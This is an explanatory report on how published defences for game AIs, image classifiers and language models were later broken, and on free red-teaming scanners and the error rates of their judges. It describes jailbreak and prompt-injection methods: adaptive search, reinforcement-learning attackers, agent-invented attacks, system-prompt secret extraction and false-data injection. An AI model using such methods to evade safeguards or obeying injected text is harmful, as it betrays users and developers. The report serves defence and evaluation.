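The repairs also help only people who install a new network, though this matters little for a board game. Anyone can still download KataGo's older networks, including the one from June 2022. This is useful for researchers, but it leaves users to choose a repaired network themselves. In the 2023 forum thread, one player guessed that the KataGo bots on the server where Pelrine had won were still running without the repair.

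### The networks of 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed since these tests. In May 2024 the project released the first of a series of larger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because their software would have needed extra work to run them. Outside contributors provided stronger networks in March and April 2026. In August 2026 KataGo switched its self-play to transformers, and one of these is now its strongest network.

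Nobody seems to have published a test of any of the 2025 or 2026 networks against retrained cyclic or gift attackers. The new networks may well handle rings better, since KataGo has played tens of millions of games over the years and Wu has had time to add more positions. But greater strength did not remove the weakness before, and the one transformer that Tseng and colleagues tried still had it. Before that experiment, Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

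In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match in which he had a two-stone head start. This is KataGo's most famous recent defeat, but it doesn't settle the question because Shin does not appear to have used the weakness. The Korea Times reports that he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting in the decisive game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he won the second game by cutting a large group in the centre in two.

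A university group could run a proper test, though someone would first have to adapt the attack software to the new networks. The software and the networks are free, and the last successful attack took 293 GPU-days on a type of chip that was already seven years old.

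## Published defences, tested again by other researchers

The repairs to KataGo seemed to work until someone trained a new attacker against them. Dozens of published defences for image classifiers and language models have failed in the same way. Their designers tested them and reported good results, and then other researchers attacked them harder. A small group does much of this retesting. Nicholas Carlini, for example, co-wrote the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies that make up most of the record.

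### Hidden gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The designers of all nine had reported good results against attackers who know the model's weights. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the defences completely and one partly, while staying within the limits the designers had set for attackers.

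All seven defences hid the gradient that attacks such as PGD follow, so those attacks failed even though changes to the input that would fool the network still existed.

*Thermometer encoding* was one of the seven. A network normally receives a pixel's brightness as a number *x* between 0 and 1. The encoding replaces this number with a row of *l* digits, in which digit *k* is 1 if *x* > *k*/*l* and 0 otherwise. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 leaves the digits unchanged, and the seventh digit becomes 1 only above 0.7. Between these thresholds the gradient is zero, so PGD cannot use it to determine how to change the pixel.

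The designers knew this and wrote a special attack for encoded pictures. Under that attack, a CIFAR-10 network kept 50% accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% with the encoding and adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network but calculated the gradient as if the staircase were a smooth ramp, the same kind of method that later exposed MeanSparse. Accuracy fell to 0% with the encoding alone and 30% with both. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% without any encoding, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack, because the network had trained against an attack too weak to prepare it for a better one.

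In the designers' own results, pictures made to fool a different network lowered the accuracy to 67%, while an attack that used the defended network's weights lowered it only to 80%. RobustBench now flags this kind of result, where an attack without the weights does better than one with them, as a warning sign. Other warning signs are a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, and an attack that still fails when there is no limit on how much it can change the picture.

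Randomness can hide gradients too. One defence randomly resized each picture and placed it at a random position inside a larger frame. Its designers called an attack on many random settings at once "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random settings, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the level its designers had reported.

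### Thirteen more

Designers soon began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none used them in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to see whether the better testing had made defences stronger. They broke all thirteen using only well-known techniques.

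Many designers had tested their own defences with an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers on attacks were partly responsible, because they usually showed only the final, successful attack and not the steps that led to it. In their own paper they therefore described their reasoning for each defence, starting with their first reading of its paper.

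One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. As its designers intended, the slightest change to a picture then makes the network's scores jump, which ruins the gradient. They reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a network that also had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

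Another defence tried to detect attacked pictures by adding noise and checking whether the network's scores changed unusually. In its designers' tests, it caught 71.4% of attacks. The attacks they used leave the network either unusually confident or close to switching to another category. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its scores resembled those of an ordinary picture from another category, and the detector caught none of these pictures.

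Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply. By March 2025, later analysis had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences for image classifiers were ineffective. This total does not give a failure rate, because nobody has attacked every published defence with the same care.

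### What "code available" is worth

Retesting a defence is much easier with the original code, although published code may not run. Only four of the nine defences from 2018 had complete code online, while the designers of all thirteen defences in the 2020 study had published their code or sent it on request.

For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) wanted a large collection of defences on which to test AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results. They began with 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted on the preprint site arXiv in ten years. A simple classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652 that might describe a defence. The team then selected by hand 211 defences that had public code and differed in ways that matter to an attacker. They got 46 of the 211 (22%)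 to run.

Most of the others failed because the code needed a version of a software library that was no longer in use, or because nobody had written down how to install the code or train the model. Carlini and colleagues gave up on most of them after a few hours, and they stress that this does not make the papers wrong. But outside researchers are unlikely to attack a defence that an expert cannot get running in an afternoon, and companies are even less likely to use it in a product. RobustBench largely avoids the problem because its maintainers ask for the trained weights and run the test themselves.

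The 46 papers yielded 51 working implementations, because some papers contain several defences and some defences have several versions. Carlini and colleagues added 24 cleanly written implementations from the self-study course that Google Research built for GARD. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures and had to write a program that altered the pictures within a fixed limit. The agent succeeded if the network's accuracy fell below half of its normal value. The figures for the newest models come from the July 2025 conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

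| Agent | Published | Real research code broken (%) | Teaching code broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 13 | 75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 21 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 30 | 79 |
| Several agents combined | July 2025 | 37 | 87 |

The agents had the same trouble with old code as the humans did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real implementations into a form it could attack, and got usable gradients from 22. None of the models tested in March broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an older library, because they kept calling functions that version lacked. A low success rate on real code is therefore partly due to messy code, which makes it weaker evidence that the defences are good.

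### Agents that invent attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had insisted that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AI agents have since weakened the rule.

*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write new attack algorithms for language models. An agent starts with 33 published attacks, their results and a program that scores each new attack using a fixed amount of computation. It codes a variant, reads the score and tries again, about 100 times. The attacks need white-box access because they use the model's gradients to find a short string of text that forces a chosen output.

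In one experiment, the agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that OpenAI released for judging whether messages are safe. The best existing attack got 47.5% of 40 dangerous requests past it, and the agents' best attack got 80% past. In the other experiment, the agents developed attacks by trying to make three small, unrelated models produce random text. The best of these attacks then succeeded in all 50 tests on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist hidden instructions. The best earlier automated method, after careful tuning, succeeded 82% of the time.

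The agents had few new ideas. They mostly recombined parts of published attacks and adjusted the settings, and they did far worse without the library. Decades of security practice suggest that open attack research helps both attackers and defenders, and here an agent used it directly to build stronger attacks. *Claudini* proposes testing every new defence against at least this kind of automated search.

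*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacker model without a human expert and found failures in both systems within days. From one version to the next, resistance had risen in some categories of harm and fallen in others, so a designer would have to repeat the test on each new version rather than rely on earlier results.

### Twelve defences for language models

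Most defences for language models deal with one of two threats. In a *jailbreak*, the user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email, and gets the model to act against the user's wishes. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the result they wanted.

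Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that researchers who moved from images to language models had largely forgotten the lessons of 2018 and 2020. Many tested their defences on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a standard attack program with little computation. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences of four types:

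- *Extra wording.* Spotlighting marks off text with special symbols so that the model can tell what to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage that a computer has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- *Training on known attacks.* Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop injections.
- *Detectors.* Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that label text as safe or unsafe.
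- *Secret checks.* Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same actions again, the text it read must have caused them.

The attackers could have white-box access, or black-box access with or without the probabilities behind each output. They could also know how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power it would take.

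All their attacks repeatedly propose text, score the result and revise the best attempts. They used four methods. The gradient method resembles PGD, but it is unreliable on text because one word can't be changed gradually into another, and they used it only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning method, a language model proposes attacks and further training rewards the ones that score well. In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the most promising attempts and another model grades the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 tries. The fourth method relied on people, more than 500 of whom took part in a contest with prizes.

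The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. With Data Sentinel in place, the model completed the attacker's substitute task correctly more than 80% of the time, about as often as with no defence. MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of a standard set of injections, and the search method raised that to 96%.

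The researchers tested the other defences against the search method on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an assistant handles email, files and travel bookings. The table compares the search method's results with those of AgentDojo's own fixed attack. The first column of figures shows how often the assistant completed its proper tasks. The table also gives the median number of tries before the first successful attack.

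| Defence | Tasks done, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Fixed attack, Gemini (%) | Search, Gemini (%) | Tries, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini (%) | Tries, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 | 75 | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 14 | 47 | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 14 | 69 | 38 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 21 | 75 | 45 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 | 56 | 76 |
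| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 30 | 81 | 81 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 20 | 71 | 110 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 | 49 | 82 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search method succeeded 75% of the time when the model had no added defence. Anyone who tested a new defence on this model using only the fixed attack would have measured perfect protection, even if the defence did nothing.

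PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting may have given GPT-5 Mini some real protection, since the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47%. However, the search ran only once per case, and its results vary a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues think more attempts would also break GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they did not show it.

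As a group, people did better than the automated search. In the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had attacked, at least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

At least one designer has since followed the advice to attack one's own defence. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tailored an attack to one detector in his free program prompt-shield, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 19 out of 20 to none. He did the same to a second detector, which went from catching every attack to catching none, but the program's full set of detectors still caught all 20 of those attacks. That is encouraging, although he aimed them at one detector and not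 at the whole set.

### What a higher price is worth

The twelve success rates cannot be used to rank the defences, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. They used different test sets for different defences and chose whichever attack they expected to work. They also defined success differently. For StruQ it meant getting the model to print a certain phrase, and for Circuit Breakers it meant getting a harmful answer. The results show that the original tests were too weak, but a buyer who wants to know which detector is best would need a common test like RobustBench's.

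A more serious objection is that the attacks had an unlimited budget. Any defence fails eventually if an attacker can keep trying, but real attackers have limited time and money. In this study, though, successful searches typically needed only 13 to 110 tries. The search's bigger advantage was that it could watch the assistant respond to every attempt. A criminal who hides text in a stranger's email usually sees nothing unless the attack works. He could practise first on his own account with the same product, but he might not know which defences the victim has.

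Researchers disagree about whether making attacks harder counts as progress. Athalye and colleagues argued that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that experts and algorithms can still consistently get around the safeguards of leading AI systems, but counts it as an advantage that developers have greatly increased the effort required.

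The contest results partly support both views. On one task, 11.1% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. An attacker would therefore need about 250 attempts instead of about nine. On the same task, MELON had no measurable benefit for GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, where the success rate was 1.9% without it and 2.4% with it. Attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Participants differed in skill and effort, so these comparisons are only approximate.

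Whether it matters that an attack takes 250 attempts depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone trying to jailbreak a model on their own computer can keep trying for hours. Someone attacking a company's assistant might trigger an alarm on the third try, in which case a defence that multiplies the attempts needed by 25 is useful. It also stops people who give up easily, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for this. Such a defence shouldn't be relied on where one success in 250 attempts would be a disaster and nobody is monitoring failed attempts.

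### Filtering the output

Some defences do not depend on a model recognising an attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access token, into a chatbot's standing instructions and had an AI agent try to extract them. The agent sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from the replies. The chatbot and the agent both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

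| Defence | Round in which a near-complete leak occurred |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Marking off the user's input | 84 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | none in 500 |

The output filter is a few lines of ordinary code. It compares each reply with the chatbot's instructions and blocks the reply if they share a piece of text. The chatbot leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, whether the filter was used alone or with the other defences. (The description lists six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total, so 15,000 may be the number for each of the two set-ups.) When Deep and colleagues removed the filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but none revealed a complete secret.

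This filter only compares text, so it can't be persuaded to make an exception. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke are themselves models, which have to estimate whether a text is harmful. The filter's task is also much easier, because it only has to look for three secrets, however the request is worded.

However, the perfect score was close to certain before the experiment began. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only when a secret or a piece of the instructions appeared word for word in the reply, which is what the filter blocks. If the chatbot had given away the token in code or one letter at a time, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. They also did not test conversations with several turns. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells tests of this kind.

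The filter therefore guarantees only that listed strings never leave the system in their plain form. That is useful for an access token, but there is no list of every sentence that could help someone build a weapon. For secrets, Deep and colleagues also recommend the simpler measure of keeping them out of the model's instructions altogether, since the model can't reveal a password it was never given.

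### Limiting what injected text can do

An assistant that reads email for its user has to see untrusted text, but its designers can limit the effects of that text. CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this by dividing the work between two models.

Suppose a user asks her assistant to send meeting notes to Anna. The first model receives only this request and writes a plan: open the notes, look up Anna's address, send the notes there. The second model reads the notes but cannot take any action. An instruction hidden in the notes to forward all her email to a stranger has no effect, because the plan was finished before any model read the notes.

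Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their study because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. The reason is sound, but five of them had helped to design CaMeL, so it would be good for other researchers to try attacking these designs. Nasr and colleagues add that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce how much an assistant can do. For example, if the user says "deal with whatever Anna asks for in her email", the assistant can't write its plan before reading the email.

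A fixed plan also does not protect the data that flows through it. An attacker who can change Anna's entry in the address book can make the assistant send the notes to the wrong person without adding a step to the plan. CaMeL can therefore track where each piece of data came from and apply rules, such as requiring the user's approval for an address from an untrusted source. A strict version also tracks indirect influence. For example, if the plan is to email the whole team when the notes mention a deadline, a false deadline triggers the email even though the email contains no text from the notes.

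*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested these versions on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Ordinary hidden instructions succeeded in 0.2% of cases with no defence beyond the model's own training, and in at most 0.7% with any of the added defences. These low rates may not hold against other attacks, since AgentDojo's fixed attack also never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the search method succeeded three times out of four. When the attackers planted false data instead of instructions, the strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack. All the other defences, including the two looser versions of CaMeL, let through between 22.2% and 50.0%.

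Zero is more convincing here than in the twelve original tests, because it follows from how the system works and does not depend on a model's judgement. But a guarantee of this kind covers only what it specifies. Image classifiers can have *certified* defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that makes changes larger than the limit but still hard to see. The network then gives a wrong answer and the defence certifies it, even though the proof is correct. CaMeL's weak points would be badly written rules, or a user who approves every request without reading it.

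Several teams proposed further designs of this kind in 2026. *APEX* (October 2026) describes a defence that protects an agent just before it acts, and reports that no adaptive attack succeeded on two test sets and that the agent remained useful. Its designers also tried an automated attack on AgentDojo, but left it out of the adaptive results because it did hardly better than the original attacks and so tested the defence little further. They note that a proper test on AgentDojo would need stronger attacks, which other researchers have had only about two months to develop.

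## Free scanners for language models

A company with a chatbot on its website can rarely hire specialists to design attacks on it. It can instead download a scanner, a free program that sends a language model hundreds or thousands of known attacks, scores the replies and reports how often each kind of attack worked. Running a scan takes little expertise, but interpreting the report is harder because the scores come from other programs, which often misjudge replies.

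### Probes and detectors

One of the most widely used scanners is NVIDIA's garak. It works much like Nmap, a program that finds the computers on a network by sending them messages and analysing the responses. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe a scan that goes roughly as follows:

1. The user chooses a target. It can be a model on her own computer, a commercial model that she reaches over the internet, or any other program that takes in text and returns text.
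2. garak loads a set of *probes*, each of which looks for one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts. Some try well-known jailbreaks or ask for malware. Another checks whether the model recommends software packages that don't exist, because a criminal could publish a harmful package under the invented name.
3. If the user wishes, garak first alters the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them.
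4. *Detectors* score each reply. The simple ones search for certain words, and others are small models trained to recognise, say, toxic language. The detector for invented packages looks up each name in the public register.
5. garak saves every prompt and reply, lists the successful attacks separately, and produces a web page with the most successful probes at the top.

Most probes send a fixed list of prompts. One exception uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to hold a conversation with the target and steer it towards toxic language. Even with this weak attacker, all seven models in a trial gave some toxic replies, from 1.0% of replies for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for the open model OPT.

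Derczynski and colleagues see no point in using garak's results as a benchmark, because users choose different probes for each scan and the same reply can be a serious fault in one product and harmless in another. For example, a model that writes insults on request would embarrass a bank but might be useful to a novelist. They intend garak's report as a list of possible weak points for people to examine.

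### Three other tools

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, gives specialists components for building their own attacks. Microsoft's red team had used it in more than 100 operations by 2024, according to *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024). It is particularly suited to multi-turn attacks. One model plays the attacker, a second scores each reply, and the attacker revises its approach until it succeeds or runs out of turns. In a demonstration, GPT-4o used this method to extract the passwords from the first four levels of Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot tries to keep a password secret.

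Promptfoo is for application developers, who describe tests in a configuration file and can run them automatically whenever they change the application. Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a general framework for testing models and agents, including what they can do and how they fail.

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) took the following details from the projects' code pages on 9 November.

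| Tool | Owner | Latest release in 2026 | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | 0.17.1, 16 October | Apache 2.0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 1.1.0, 4 September | MIT |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 0.125.1, 25 October | MIT |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | 0.3.288, 7 November | MIT |

### Ten successes in 200 tries

Suppose a scanner tries one probe 200 times and records 10 successes, a rate of 5%. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The detector can make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a failed attack that it counts as a success, and a *false negative* is a success that it misses. If it flags 3% of failed attacks and misses 20% of successes, the best estimate is

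real successes = (10 − 0.03 × 200) / (1 − 0.03 − 0.20) = 4 / 0.77 ≈ 5.

To check this, start with 5 real successes. The detector catches 4 of them and also flags about 6 of the 195 failed attacks, which makes 10. More than half of the recorded successes are therefore mistakes, and the real rate is about 2.5%. Other detectors could record the same 10 successes for very different models:

| Failed attacks flagged (%) | Successes missed (%) | Estimated real successes in 200 tries |
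|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 |
| 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |

False positives matter a great deal in these scans because most attacks fail, so even a low false positive rate can flag many harmless replies.

Chance also makes the results uncertain. Even with a perfect detector, 10 successes in 200 tries are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 9%. AppSec Santa, a website that catalogues security tools, reports that garak has calculated such ranges since version 0.14.1. A model can also refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, therefore recommends automated tests at scale to estimate how likely a failure is.

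### How often the judges are wrong

Many scanners now use a language model as the detector, usually called a *judge*. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process audio, compares one judge with human labels on 500 replies. The judge agreed with the human labels on 454 of them, or 91%. It missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies, but it flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 14%. At that rate, it would count about 27 successful attacks in 200 attempts against a model that never gave an unsafe reply. In all 43 cases, the model had refused and then added something harmless on the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous.

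Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four free judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. They then had a language model retell the replies as stories, which did not change how a person labelled them. In another test, they added harmless text before and after each original reply.

| Judge | Harmless replies flagged (%) | Harmful replies missed (%) | Missed when retold as stories (%) | Missed with harmless text around them (%) |
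|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 10 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| WildGuard | 12 | 2 | 12 | 100 |

Each harmful reply counts for two percentage points, so the small differences may be due to chance. But WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original replies, missed every harmful reply when harmless text surrounded it. A developer who wanted a misleadingly good scan result could in principle train a model to pad its answers this way.

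*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger check of 6,642 replies from four open models under attack. A judge called StrongREJECT had flagged all of these replies as harmful, but human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases (22%), even though they counted instructions that would not have worked in practice as harmful. Four other judges, including HarmBench and Llama Guard 3, were on average only slightly better than a coin flip at telling the harmful replies from the rest.

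However, this test was harder than an ordinary scan because it left out the replies that StrongREJECT had rated safe, including most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The chance-level result therefore applies to doubtful cases, and a judge's accuracy over a whole scan should be higher.

Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to benefit from a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N, for example, made up to 10,000 attempts per request in this study. If all 10,000 replies were harmless and the judge wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would still flag about ten, and a single flagged reply is enough for the attack to count as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends requiring several flagged replies per request and correcting success rates for the judge's known errors. A researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that one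 judge, StrongREJECT, can score the same prompt differently each time, but he thought that misclassifications were rare.

### Four scanners, four models

Scanners that measure the same thing should at least agree on which models are weakest. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran four free scanners (garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval) on the same four models. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak attempts that each scanner recorded as successful.

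| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73 | 39 | 59 | 55 |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8 | 7 | 30 | 9 |
| Giskard | 90 | 57 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51 | 45 | 47 | 49 |

More than half of garak's jailbreaks worked on GPT-4o, compared with 9% of PyRIT's. Command R was the weakest model in three of the scanners' results, but Mistral Small was by far the weakest in PyRIT's. The scanners use different attacks, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

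Their detectors differ too. Brokman and colleagues labelled over 1,000 replies by hand and found that garak's detectors were wrong about successful attacks up to 37% of the time. PyRIT and Giskard, which rely more on language models as judges, did better. Some of the published error figures must be misprints, though. For one group of 20 prompts, the paper lists PyRIT's error as 0.1%, but a single mistake would make it 5%.

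The mistakes were often simple. One detector treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon. The language-model judges failed in less predictable ways. In one case, the target gave both a refusal and a harmful answer, as the attacker had asked. The judge identified the harmful part but rated the reply safe because it included a refusal.

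Brokman and colleagues proposed requiring a scanner to reach a minimum accuracy in recognising successful attacks of a given kind before it qualifies to test for them. They used scanner versions from late 2024, when garak was at 0.9, so the error rates they found may not apply to the current tools. The proposal still makes sense, because a user who sees only the attack success rate can't tell how much of it comes from detector errors.

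### What a clean scan leaves open

A model can still be vulnerable when a scan records no successful attacks. If all 200 attempts are recorded as failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 3% if the detector misses half of the successes. At either rate, an attacker who can send a few hundred prompts would have a good chance of getting through.

Even those figures apply only to attacks like the ones in the probe. GPT-5 Mini, for example, withstood AgentDojo's fixed attack but not an adaptive search. Public prompts also become less useful as developers train models to refuse them. Derczynski and colleagues point out that this has probably happened to the conversations they used to build their GPT-2 attacker, because developers have widely used them to make models safer. To keep the attacker current, garak can retrain it on prompts that worked in the user's own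 scans.

Scanners don't test for every weakness. garak's probes were all in English in 2024, and the tool doesn't check the software around the model. A chatbot might refuse every harmful request in the scan and still have access to customer files it shouldn't be able to open.

### Mozilla's undisclosed probes

One way to keep a scanner current is to pay people to report new attacks. 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, runs a *bug bounty*, a programme that rewards researchers who find new ways to manipulate AI systems. It turns some of their findings into probes for its own scanner, which it built on garak and released under a free licence. The scanner adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans and comparisons between models to garak.

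The free version came with 179 probes from the wider community and six from the bounty programme, according to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*. All six had worked against AI systems in public use. Paying customers also get nearly 500 probes based on attacks that Mozilla has not yet disclosed.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some probes private. Developers can't train their models on prompts they have never seen, so an undisclosed probe is a better test than a public one. Customers' fees presumably also help pay for the bounties. But a charity that runs the free version could pass all 185 public probes and still be vulnerable to attacks that paying customers already know about. Mozilla says it will release more probes as it discloses the attacks behind them, though its announcement gives no timetable.

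### Who maintains the scanners

Scanners need constant work because attacks and models keep changing. Companies pay for much of that work and may stop if their priorities change.

Microsoft released its scanner Counterfit in 2021, after 25 of 28 surveyed organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. Counterfit gave security staff a simple way to run attacks from existing libraries, including IBM's toolbox ART, and Microsoft regularly used it on its own services. Chatbots then became popular, and by 2024 Lopez Munoz and colleagues, writing for Microsoft's red team, listed Counterfit among the older tools that lacked attacks on the new generative models. The team was developing PyRIT instead. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped create both tools, now works at the security company Dreadnode. Counterfit's licence lets other people continue developing it, but they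 would need to find the time and money.

In March 2026, while Promptfoo was still growing, OpenAI announced that it would buy the company for an undisclosed price (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities*, 2026). In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and promised to keep it open source. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that work inside companies.

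OpenAI can afford more engineers than a start-up can. When Promptfoo's developers find a new weakness in OpenAI's models, they also now work for the company that can fix it. New releases have continued, and anyone who dislikes the direction can copy the code and carry on separately. (The free edition now has a limit of 10,000 probes a month, according to Agent Security Index.)

OpenAI has a potential conflict of interest because companies can use Promptfoo to compare its models with those of its competitors. It could neglect attacks that make its own models look bad, and outsiders who inspect the code would not see probes that were never written. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this. NVIDIA and Microsoft also release their own models, so the same concern applies to their scanners. According to the project's website, volunteers also update NVIDIA's *garak*, and this gives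 some protection. Inspect belongs to a government, whose priorities can also change. A cautious user could run a second scanner with a different owner, although the two scanners' results would probably differ for other reasons too.

### A scan by an AI agent

Dreadnode is also about to change owners, since the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy it in November 2026. Dreadnode's developers want to automate most of the manual work of scanning. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes instructions in plain language. It chooses from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways to reword or encode a prompt, then writes and runs the necessary program and reports the results.

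In a test on Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025, the agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours. The attacks were aimed at 68 harmful or discriminatory goals, and the agent reported a success rate of 85%.

The 85% is the share of attacks that produced a "finding", 573 out of 674. But the same results list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The full and partial jailbreaks add up to 421, which is also the number of findings with medium severity or higher. The other 152 findings had low severity, so they were apparently refusals that the judge scored as slightly harmful. The success rate for full jailbreaks alone was 59.5%.

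That figure also depends on one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which both generated the attacks and scored the replies. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that models used this way can overrate the harm in a reply, and their platform lets people correct the scores. They do not report an error rate for Kimi K2.

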